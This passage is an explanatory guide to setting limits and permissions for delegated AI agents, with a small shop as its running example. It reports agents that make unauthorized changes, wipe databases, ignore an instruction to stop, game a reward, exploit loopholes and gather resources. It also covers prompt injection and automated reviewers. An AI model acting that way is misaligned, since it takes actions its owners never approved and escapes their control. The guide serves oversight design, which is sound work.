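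The study also used a small and unusual sample of twenty computer science students at one university. The email task always came second, so the order could have affected the ratings. It also differed from the submission check in several ways, including its social awkwardness, and separating the effects of these differences would take an experiment that varied reversibility and visibility independently. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them to the user first, so the students were partly judging one product's design.

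The study is a good reason for an owner to agree in advance on which actions the agent may complete alone, and to see a few examples of actions that reach customers before allowing them. It doesn't show where mistakes are most likely or most expensive.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked about a much wider range of tasks. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, for 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to all (4).

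People wanted AI to do the most in travel (average rating 2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by learning (2.26), household management (2.09), personal finance (2.07), workplace tasks (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93). They wanted it to do the least in mental health (1.51), where 31.8% of ratings were "none". Across all areas, about 41% of ratings were "a lot" or "the entire amount", and 16% were "none".

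The communication scenarios were drafting messages, translating, summarizing conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. None described an agent sending a personal email unreviewed, so the high score for communication doesn't necessarily conflict with the students' reaction to the email. One respondent wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

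Wheeler and colleagues interpret the open-ended answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep the final say. Of 2,156 usable answers about how the AI should work, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task, and 25.6% included both. Only 8.8% included an explicit request to keep review, approval or a veto. The question didn't mention approval, so this figure probably underestimates how many people want it. People may also think less about approval when they imagine a task than when they see an email being sent.

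Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Each additional point of trust in the agent was associated with about 0.47 more points on the delegation scale, after adjusting for other factors. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Neither privacy concerns nor the task's effect on people the respondent cared about independently predicted willingness to delegate, though trust may already reflect some of those concerns. Even so, an owner's willingness to delegate a task is a poor test of whether it could hurt someone else.

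All of these scenarios were hypothetical. Nobody watched an agent make a mistake, and the main question asked people to assume that the AI could do the whole job. Most respondents were also familiar with AI, and 61.9% had a positive attitude toward it. The survey is better evidence of which tasks people would like to hand over than of what they would tolerate once an agent was doing them. The median respondent would pay $5 a month for an automated version of a task. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, ten minutes of checking a month would take $5 worth of time.

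### A rule for asking or acting

Preferences aren't enough to decide whether an agent should stop and ask about a particular refund. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats such choices as a problem of expected value. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an email the user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

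Let *q* be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected value of acting is *q* times the value of acting when the user wants it, plus (1 − *q*) times the value of acting when the user doesn't. The expected values of asking and of doing nothing are calculated the same way, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, asking first is worth 0.9 if they want it and 0.8 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5 if they want it and 0.9 if not. If *q* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values are *q* for acting, 0.8 + 0.1*q* for asking and 0.9 − 0.4*q* for doing nothing. The program should do nothing when *q* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and about 89%, and act when it is higher. These thresholds depend on the values chosen. Horvitz notes, for example, that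 an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then be surer before it acts.

For an agent that has already proposed an action, a simpler version in money is enough. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the owner pays *c* and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

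*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose a $40 refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, and asking the owner about it takes a minute of their time, which costs $0.50. If the owner catches every error, asking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $40 × 1 = $0.80, so the agent should ask. If the owner catches only half, asking prevents an average loss of $0.40, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Asking breaks even when the owner catches 62.5% of errors. Reviewers may not catch that many, since people who judged every action in Yan's experiment stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task.

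A low *d* is a reason not to ask, but not evidence that the action is safe. Going ahead without asking still has an expected loss of $0.80 per refund. If that is too much, the owner can lower the refund limit, or have the agent attach the order and the customer's photograph to each request so that errors are easier to spot.

Asking about some requests can also be worthwhile even when the average error rate is too low to justify asking about all of them. Suppose the shop gets twenty such refund requests a day. Four depend on a photograph and each have a 9% chance of error, while the other sixteen each have a 0.25% chance, for an average of 2%. If the reviewer catches half the errors, asking about all twenty costs $10 a day and prevents $8 of losses. Asking only about the four that depend on a photograph costs $2 and prevents $7.20. The owner could therefore start the two kinds of refund at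 different stages.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to an agent's clarifying questions. The agent considers the possible answers, estimates how well it could act after each one, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. In tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. A shop's owner has to estimate *L*, however, whereas the researchers set the stakes themselves for the guessing game and the diagnoses, at 1 point for the right animal and 10 for the right disease.

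Some questions are also more justified than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times agents can interrupt and adds an extra penalty for avoidable questions. It is useful to ask a shopper for a size they never mentioned, but not for a price on the product page. Similarly, the shop's agent shouldn't ask the owner for an order date it could look up.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that an agent can get information by acting if the user can correct the action afterwards. If an agent files a message under the wrong label and sees the owner move it, the agent learns what it would have learned by asking. This is another reason to let mail labeling start without approval.

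### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts the errors a reviewer prevents but not the errors a reviewer makes. If the owner wrongly refuses 2% of good refunds, and each refusal costs $20 in lost business, asking loses about $0.39 per request. Even if the owner catches every bad refund, the benefit of asking falls from $0.80 to about $0.41, less than the $0.50 that asking costs. The rule also leaves out delegation regret. The students wanted to approve an email that most of them thought was fine, and an owner who feels the same may reasonably pay for more questions than the rule justifies.

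Omitting harm to third parties is more serious. Horvitz defined the value of an action as its value to the user, so an owner who follows that definition will leave customers' losses out of *L*. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a mug is safe to microwave, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the owner counts only the $15 mug, asking is worth at most 1.5 cents. If a mistake would also cause a burn that costs the customer $2,000, counting that loss raises the value of asking to about $2. The owner can add other people's losses to *L*, but those people have no say in the estimate.

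The rule also works poorly for rare catastrophic losses, because it uses the average loss, which can be the same for one loss that closes the business as for many small ones that don't. Suppose the agent updates the shop's order database twenty times a day, and each update has a one in 100,000 chance of wiping it, at a cost of $20,000. Asking is worth at most $0.20 per update, so the rule favors acting. Over a year, though, the chance of losing the database is about 7%, and a small shop might not survive the loss.

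The owner also couldn't measure a risk that small. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, the owner would need to see about 300,000 updates without a failure, which would take 41 years at twenty a day. Having the agent ask about every update would be a poor remedy, because the owner would soon stop reading the requests. Keeping a backup that the agent can't reach, or withholding its ability to delete, would be better.

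The rule also treats each action as a separate decision. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, argue that Horvitz's approach does not extend to long tasks, in which one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Most of the eight people they watched supervising agents checked the final result, searched from the beginning for the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Their model therefore spaces checkpoints to minimize the total expected time, including both checks and repairs, with checkpoints closer together where the agent's steps are less reliable.

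In a test with 48 people, a simulated agent made mistakes in shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. The model's scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred them. The model assumes that a task has clearly right and wrong outcomes, so it suits an agent that fills in a hundred product listings better than one with an open-ended goal.

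When the goal is open-ended, the owner may do better to review the agent's policies than its individual actions. Suppose that at stage 5 the agent decides to offer store credit before any refund. If this has a 2% chance of being a mistake, and the mistake would cost the shop $10 for each of 500 customers before anyone noticed, the expected loss is $100. An owner who would catch the mistake half the time saves an expected $50 by reading the proposal. Ten minutes of reading costs $5, while checking all 500 emails at $0.50 each would cost $250.

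## Writing an open-ended assignment with limits

At stage 5, the shop's agent works from a single instruction, "Keep customers satisfied and refunds low." An owner might say the same thing to a new manager and rely on the manager's common sense for the rest. In its help page *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI advises users to avoid vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." This is a privacy precaution, since an agent that reads email may find a malicious message containing its own instructions. But a vague assignment would cause trouble even if no message were malicious.

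### What the outcome leaves out

Economists have long studied why contracts between people don't cover everything, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. A complete contract would set out what the agent should do in every situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time, and some things that matter can't be described clearly or checked. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the goals people give AI systems will have similar gaps, however careful the designers are.

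An open-ended goal leaves more unspecified than a chore because the person who writes a chore has already chosen the steps. Most mistakes in a labeling chore are wrong labels, but an agent asked to keep refunds low can consider any way of lowering them, including ways the owner never imagined. OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

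The gaps matter more when the owner can measure only part of the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on incentives in which paying teachers by test scores draws their effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. The shop's refund total is easier to measure than its customers' goodwill, so an agent told to look after both may do much better on refunds. One remedy from that research is to put less weight on the measurable target or leave it out.

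### Side effects

An agent can also achieve its goal while changing things nobody asked it to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Someone who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the changes in the successful runs. Ambiguous requests carried the highest risk, but the rate was still 8.4% on unambiguous tasks that contained traps. Because of the traps, these rates don't predict how often the problem would occur in an ordinary office.

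Coding agents have the same fault. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a failure of authorization rather than capability, because the extra actions often make sense for the goal but the user never approved them. In *SNARE* (2026), which used scenarios designed to provoke unauthorized actions, about one in five harmless requests led to them. The paper also cites real incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases.

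### Access, money and time

Some unrequested actions are easy to predict because they would help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro, in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk on the same idea, gives the example of a powerful chess-playing system that breaks into other machines, copies itself and tries to steal resources.

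*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The shop's agent could satisfy more customers if it had access to the courier's account, a larger refund allowance and more time.

Making the goal smaller does not necessarily solve this. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking the count and gathering resources for more checks, as long as doing so had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. An assignment therefore needs a limit on effort as well as on the result.

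Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Task AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence that follows orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Once a task is complete, further effort should not count as doing it better. The system can also ask its user questions before and during the work. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. Limited tasks should need only limited powers, but Yudkowsky warns in *Limited AGI* that gaining power is useful in so many places that designers would have to prevent it in all of them.

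These arguments are mostly about systems far more capable than a shop's email agent. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may not gather resources that are hard to get. A request for a larger refund allowance is not evidence that the agent plans to take control of the shop. Still, the arguments give the owner a good reason to limit access, money and time in every open-ended assignment, whatever the goal.

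OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has two rules on acquiring resources. The first bars models from accumulating computing power, data, passwords or other resources as an end in itself. The second prohibits acquiring resources unless the model's instructions explicitly authorize it. The second rule therefore covers the case Omohundro and Bostrom describe, which the first does not, where an agent gathers resources as a means to its user's goal.

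### How well agents infer unstated limits

Much of this theory predates agents built on language models, which can infer many limits from context. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't cover vases. A person hired for the same job would walk around the vase, since law and custom add implied terms to the contract. A language model has learned about such customs from text. OpenAI wants its models to consider the intent behind an instruction, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* it expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects.

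The objection is largely right about obvious limits. The owner doesn't need to write "do not insult the customers", but agents are less dependable when they have to look for the limit. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks based on iPhone actions, each with requirements that the user hadn't stated. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space shouldn't delete active projects or files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Agents that partly failed often acted without looking for information they could have found.

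That figure overstates how often agents fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and the agents couldn't ask questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but newer models didn't always do better in their tests, where GPT-5 scored 44.9% and GPT-5.1 only 20.5%.

A short statement of limits can greatly reduce unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do. The review suggests that the agent had been relying on that sentence rather than inferring the limits from the task.

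An agent can also understand what the user means and still not do it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it always recognized that the user wanted more than one. Other models were more generous, and all the models tested are now old. But the shop's instruction creates a similar conflict, because the agent has to keep refunds low while dealing with customers who want them.

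### The parts of an assignment

OpenAI requires its models to have a "scope of autonomy" that they share with the user. This scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause. The company recommends recording it in structured fields, such as the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the deadline, so that software can check it. A full assignment for the shop needs a few more parts.

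The **outcome** should be a state that the agent can reach. "Keep refunds low" sets no point at which refunds are low enough, so the agent can always do better by refusing one more customer. "Pay the refunds that our returns policy promises" can be completed, and it conflicts much less with keeping customers satisfied.

The **test of success** should be something the owner can check and the agent can't easily influence. A satisfaction survey is a poor test if the agent decides who receives it. Reviewing a random sample of the agent's decisions takes longer but is harder to distort.

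A list of forbidden actions will always miss some, and a complete list of allowed actions would mean the assignment was no longer open-ended. The owner can instead allow some actions, forbid a few, and have the agent propose any others before taking them.

The **budget** should cap total spending as well as each payment. It can also limit how much of other people's time the agent uses, for instance by capping the number of photographs it may request from a customer.

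The **duration** needs an end date. OpenAI requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer expires, the model stops acting until the user confirms a new scope.

The conditions for stopping should cover failure as well as success. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) recommend setting a maximum number of attempts, a deadline and a level of uncertainty at which the agent gives up control. They point out that "keep trying" is a decision about what the software should do, and that leaving out stop conditions often leads to runaway behavior. The owner should also decide what happens to unfinished work so that, for example, a customer doesn't get the same refund twice when the agent restarts.

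The **conditions for asking** should cover the uncertainties that matter most. In an OpenAI example, a user tells an agent to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the agent sends back the dates, three hotel nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. The shop's owner could likewise have the agent draft its own assignment, but this helps only if the owner reads the draft closely enough to reject a bad one.

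### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, a proposal from April 2026, turn an assignment into a rule for individual actions. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action *a* belongs to it if

Pr[*σ*(*a*) ∧ *ε*(*a*) ∧ *π*(*a*) ∧ *ι*(*a*) | *h*, *K*] ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*)).

The left side is the probability that the action meets four conditions at once, given the history so far (*h*) and the terms of the assignment (*K*). The action must fit what the user asked for (*σ*), rest on acceptable evidence (*ε*), follow a permitted method (*π*) and fall within the agent's authority (*ι*). On the right, *R* is the severity of the action and *α* is the required probability, which never falls as severity rises.

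Suppose a customer reports a broken mug and the agent considers a $40 refund. It has to be sure enough that the customer wants a refund rather than a replacement, that the returns policy it used is current, that it has followed the shop's procedure by checking for an earlier refund, and that $40 is within its limit. If the agent is 98% sure of each condition, the probability that all four hold is between 92% and 98%, depending on how much the possible errors overlap.

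Armesto and Kolb leave the choice of *α* open, but the earlier rule for asking or acting provides one. By that rule, the agent should act alone when the probability that the action is right is at least

*α* = 1 − *c* / (*L* × *d*).

If asking costs $0.50 and the owner catches every error when asked, then to act without asking, the agent needs to be 90% sure when a mistake would cost $5, 98.75% sure at $40 and 99.9% sure at $500. So the agent should ask about the mug, though it could settle a $5 problem alone with the same confidence.

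The probability estimate is the weak point. An agent that is overconfident about a refund will probably also be overconfident that the refund is authorized, and nobody can tell 99% from 99.9% by intuition. The owner can avoid some of the guesswork by writing conditions that ordinary software can check, such as limits on the order date and amount. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a travel agent may hold a new fare without asking if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than $200, all of which software can check.

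Armesto and Kolb also show that tightening the conditions can only shrink the envelope, provided the available actions stay the same. An owner can therefore add a rule about photographs without authorizing anything new. Adding a tool changes the available actions, so the whole assignment needs another look.

The proposal is a framework without an experimental test, and both authors are executives at a company that develops related systems. They suggest measuring, among other things, whether the envelope changes when someone rewords the assignment without changing its meaning. The owner could try this by giving the agent the same twenty old complaints with each of two wordings of the assignment and comparing what it proposes to do.

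### The boundary as a software requirement

Developers usually agree on a program's requirements, meaning what it must do, before they build it. Arora and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that an agent's requirements should also define its "delegated-autonomy boundary". This covers what people may delegate to the agent, how much authority and oversight come with it, and how control returns to a person. Developers now often scatter these decisions among prompts and tool settings, where they are hard to review.

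The first of the proposal's two documents, an Agency Justification Record, explains why the job needs an agent. It records whether the steps are unpredictable, the information is unstructured, the work involves acting on several systems, people can check progress, the developers can limit the harm, and an agent would beat a simpler method by a margin chosen in advance. Some findings, such as results that nobody can verify, rule out an agent regardless of the other answers. The shop's original stage 5 would arguably fail on that point, because there is no test for "satisfied".

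The second document, an Agentic Delegation Policy, covers purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance (such as monitoring and testing), and changes over time. It sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In an example about hospital discharge, the agents may read charts and compare medication lists on their own. They may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but they may never sign a discharge order. A new version of the model has to pass tests of these boundaries as well as tests of accuracy.

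Arora and colleagues developed the documents with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested them on real projects. They recommend less detail where the risk is lower. The full set would be excessive for a small shop, but the three tiers are useful at any size.

### The shop's last stage, rewritten

Here is a fuller version of the shop's last stage. The numbers are illustrative.

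| Part | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Customers with a problem get a prompt, fair answer, and the shop pays the refunds its returns policy promises |
| Test of success | The agent decides 95% of refund requests within three working days; each week the owner rereads twenty decided requests, picked at random, and disagrees with at most one |
| Allowed means | Label and answer mail; refund up to $50 per order; offer 10% off a customer's next order; reword standard replies |
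| Forbidden means | False or unchecked statements; more than one request for a photograph; changes to prices, the returns policy or stored records; new accounts, new access or other agents |
| Budget | $500 a day for refunds and discounts together, and $10 a day for computing |
| Duration | Four weeks, unless the owner renews it |
| Stop if | A step fails three times, or the payment system reports an error; record any unfinished refund and tell the owner |
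| Ask if | A refund exceeds $50 or the day's budget; a customer mentions an injury or a lawyer; the policy doesn't cover the case; the agent wants to adopt a new policy or use a means not listed here |

This version prevents the failure in the original plan, where claiming a refund became so tiresome that customers gave up. The agent can't keep asking for photographs, and it must decide within three days. When the day's money runs out, it has to ask the owner instead of refusing the next customer.

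The agent can still steer customers away from refunds without breaking these limits. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a mug. The agent says yes, but explains that they would have to pay the postage and wait for an inspection, and offers 10% off their next order instead. The reply is accurate, and the discount is within the budget. Many customers take the discount or give up. Because they never formally request a refund, the three-day limit doesn't apply to them and they never appear in the owner's weekly sample.

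If the agent starts sending this reply to everyone, it has in effect adopted a new policy, which the owner would want to approve. But the assignment also lets it reword standard replies, so it may not ask for approval. The agent may send the reply to everyone without trying to cheat, simply because it has found that the reply settles conversations quickly. To catch such patterns, Armesto and Kolb add conditions on whole sequences of actions, such as a limit on cumulative risk. The owner could close this loophole by counting every question about returning goods as a refund request, but others would remain.

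### How much to specify

Adding a rule for every loophole would eventually defeat the purpose of delegating. If the owner wrote down the right response to every complaint, the job would be a chore again, and an ordinary program might do it more cheaply. Armesto and Kolb warn that too many terms can make a system unusable or shift the work to reviewers. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, because people may get into the habit of approving everything.

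The owner can compare the cost of writing a rule with the cost of answering questions. Suppose an unusual complaint, such as a parcel delivered to a neighbor, comes up twice a month. Working out a good rule takes half an hour, or $15 of the owner's time at $30 an hour. Answering the agent's question costs $0.50 each time, or $1 a month, so the rule would take 15 months to pay for itself. But a rule against deleting customer records takes a few seconds to write and could prevent a loss the shop can't recover from.

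Some gaps are therefore worth leaving on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes write an incomplete contract because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate it. Because the shop's assignment lasts four weeks, the owner can leave out a rule for the neighbor's parcel for now and add one at renewal if the case has come up twenty times.

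## Setting permissions that hold the agent to its stage

The shop's owner could write "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions. The agent would usually comply, but it could misread an amount or follow instructions in a malicious email to ignore the limit. A permission, by contrast, is a rule that software outside the model enforces. If the payment system rejects every refund above $50, the limit holds even when the agent makes one of these mistakes.

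Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. With read-only access, it could have suggested deletions but not made them.

Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, its coding agent. Instructions affect what the model tries to do, but the program around the model controls what it can do. Asking the model in chat to change its permission mode has no effect, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Instructions are still useful because they can cover things no software rule can check, such as whether an apology is warm enough. Also, an agent that knows its limits wastes less time attempting actions that will be blocked.

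### Ways to enforce a limit

The harness can hold rules that allow a tool call, deny it or make the agent ask first. Anthropic's developer toolkit checks deny rules, then the session's general permission mode, then allow rules. Any call still undecided goes to an approval step that the developer writes. If the owner allows every email action but denies deletion, the agent can't delete mail, because the toolkit checks the deny rule before the allow rule.

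A rule works only if the software has a record of what each tool does. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a model to sort the tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, based on their names and descriptions. On 100 tools new to the model, its main label matched people's labels 90% of the time. But when Yan simulated a rule against each kind of action, 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped got through. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It also labels tools, not individual calls, so it treats a $5 refund the same as a $5,000 one. An owner whose agent has ten tools can sort them by hand in a few minutes.

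A sandbox, which limits what an action can reach, matters most for agents that write code, since nobody can list in advance every program an agent might write. If the shop's agent analyzes refunds with a script, the owner can give the agent a copy of the figures in a sandbox without internet access. A faulty script could ruin the copy, but it couldn't change the original or send the figures to anyone. A sandbox helps less with customer email, because the agent has to contact outsiders to do the job.

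Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can also limit an agent. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that designers often give agents unrestrained access to data and tools, including ones the task doesn't need. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Meta's assistant Muse can use a person's passwords without seeing them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), so a malicious web page can't trick it into repeating one. But hiding a password doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in. An agent with the owner's full login to the payment system can do anything there that the owner can, so a separate key that can only issue refunds is much safer.

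Spending caps work best when they are enforced at the point of payment. For some Muse purchases, the payment company Stripe creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, which limits the loss on that purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Across many refunds, the worst possible loss is roughly the daily cap multiplied by the number of days between checks. With the assignment's cap of $500 a day and a weekly check, the shop could lose $3,500 before the owner noticed.

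Software can also enforce the assignment's end date. People can limit a Muse permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If the owner forgets to renew a time-limited permission, the agent stops work and somebody notices.

### When one agent delegates to another

An agent that hands work to another agent must not grant permissions it lacks itself, and should grant only those the smaller job needs. For example, the shop's agent might ask a second agent to translate a complaint from Portuguese. The translator needs the text of that one message, but doesn't need the refund key or the rest of the inbox.

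Budgets need particular care because the agent has to divide them among its helpers. If the shop's agent can refund $500 a day and gives two helpers the same limit, each helper stays within the original cap, but together they can refund $1,000 a day. The helpers' permissions should also end no later than the agent's own.

These rules don't cover a second agent that already has its own authority. Suppose the customer service agent can't delete records, but another agent that manages stock can. If the first agent asks the second to delete a customer's record, and the software checks only the second agent's permissions, the deletion goes through. The software should require both agents to have permission. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode has a separate model review each message the agent sends to another agent before the program delivers it. That model could miss a harmful request,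 so the review is weaker protection than denying the second agent access. A small shop can forbid its agent to use other agents.

### Permission settings in current products

ChatGPT can connect to apps such as email and calendars. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from the app or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads freely but asks before making changes.
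- **Allow low-risk actions:** it also makes low-risk changes unasked, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail.
- **Allow all actions:** it does anything the app supports without asking.

The last setting is not in the ordinary account-wide menu, and users may find it only for an individual app or connected account. OpenAI says that actions such as sending a message, editing or deleting a record, buying something and sharing sensitive information can need more review.

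These settings match the shop's stages poorly. Labeling a message changes it, so under "allow read actions" the agent might ask permission to label each of the hundred messages a day. Under "allow low-risk actions", OpenAI's software classifies which actions are low-risk, and the owner can't be sure in advance that labeling will count. None of the four settings includes a spending limit, so the owner would have to enforce the $50 limit in the payment system. Changing a setting doesn't revoke the access that the app's provider has granted, so the owner has to disconnect the account to end it.

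According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, workspace agents, which companies build for their staff, need a person's approval before they change anything, but an agent's author can alter this default.

Claude Code has six modes, which set what the agent may do without asking:

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands in the working folder |
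| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated reviewer approves, while the agent prepares a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to an automated reviewer's checks |
| Don't ask | Only tools that the user approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, sessions with a user present start in auto mode on every plan in current versions. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, and the program refuses calls that need approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them. Deny rules apply in every mode, even bypass. A project's own settings file can't switch on bypass mode, so the settings file in a folder downloaded from a stranger can't remove the checks.

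The mode names can be misleading. "Accept edits" also covers common file commands, including deletion, so the agent can delete files in the working folder without asking. "Don't ask" is stricter than auto mode, despite its name. It suits an agent that works while its owner sleeps, as long as the owner has listed the tools it needs.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a sandbox that determines where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy that determines when it must ask to exceed those limits. OpenAI (2026) describes the configuration for its own staff, which other users need not share. Staff can run Codex only in a sandbox where it can write in approved folders or not at all. Codex can reach expected internet addresses freely, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't reach certain others. An automated reviewer may approve its requests to act outside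 the sandbox. Employees can't override the outer limits that administrators set.

OpenAI's Dots, its always-on personal assistants, have less freedom between conversations, when they look through the user's connected apps with read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early user's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved. Dots can also run scheduled checks (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

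Limiting a dot to read-only research prevents it from sending or deleting anything by mistake while its user is away, but it may still read private data it doesn't need. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose which apps to connect and what the dot can do on its own, and that they can pause it. They can also write custom rules, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Since December 2, 2026, US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus have also been able to buy things through a feature called Wallet, which requires their approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

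Muse proposes actions, and a separate agent, Sentinel, decides whether to allow them or refers the decision to the user. Sentinel runs on the same virtual computer, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. GeekRadar reports from Meta's UK launch that Muse must get approval for every purchase, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a card. Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve by reflex, so Muse carries on with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized.

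These purchase controls can't check whether a purchase is a good one. GeekRadar gives the example of an order with the right price but the wrong shoe size. The virtual card would pay for it, and only a person who reads the order would catch the mistake.

### An experiment with rules that users write

In August 2026, Yan tested the plausible idea that people are safer if they set their own rules in advance, when no agent is waiting for an answer. The participants were 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. These included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

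Yan compared three ways of deciding whether an agent's action could run. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the user. The third group relied on four standing rules, each of which they had set to "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
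| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

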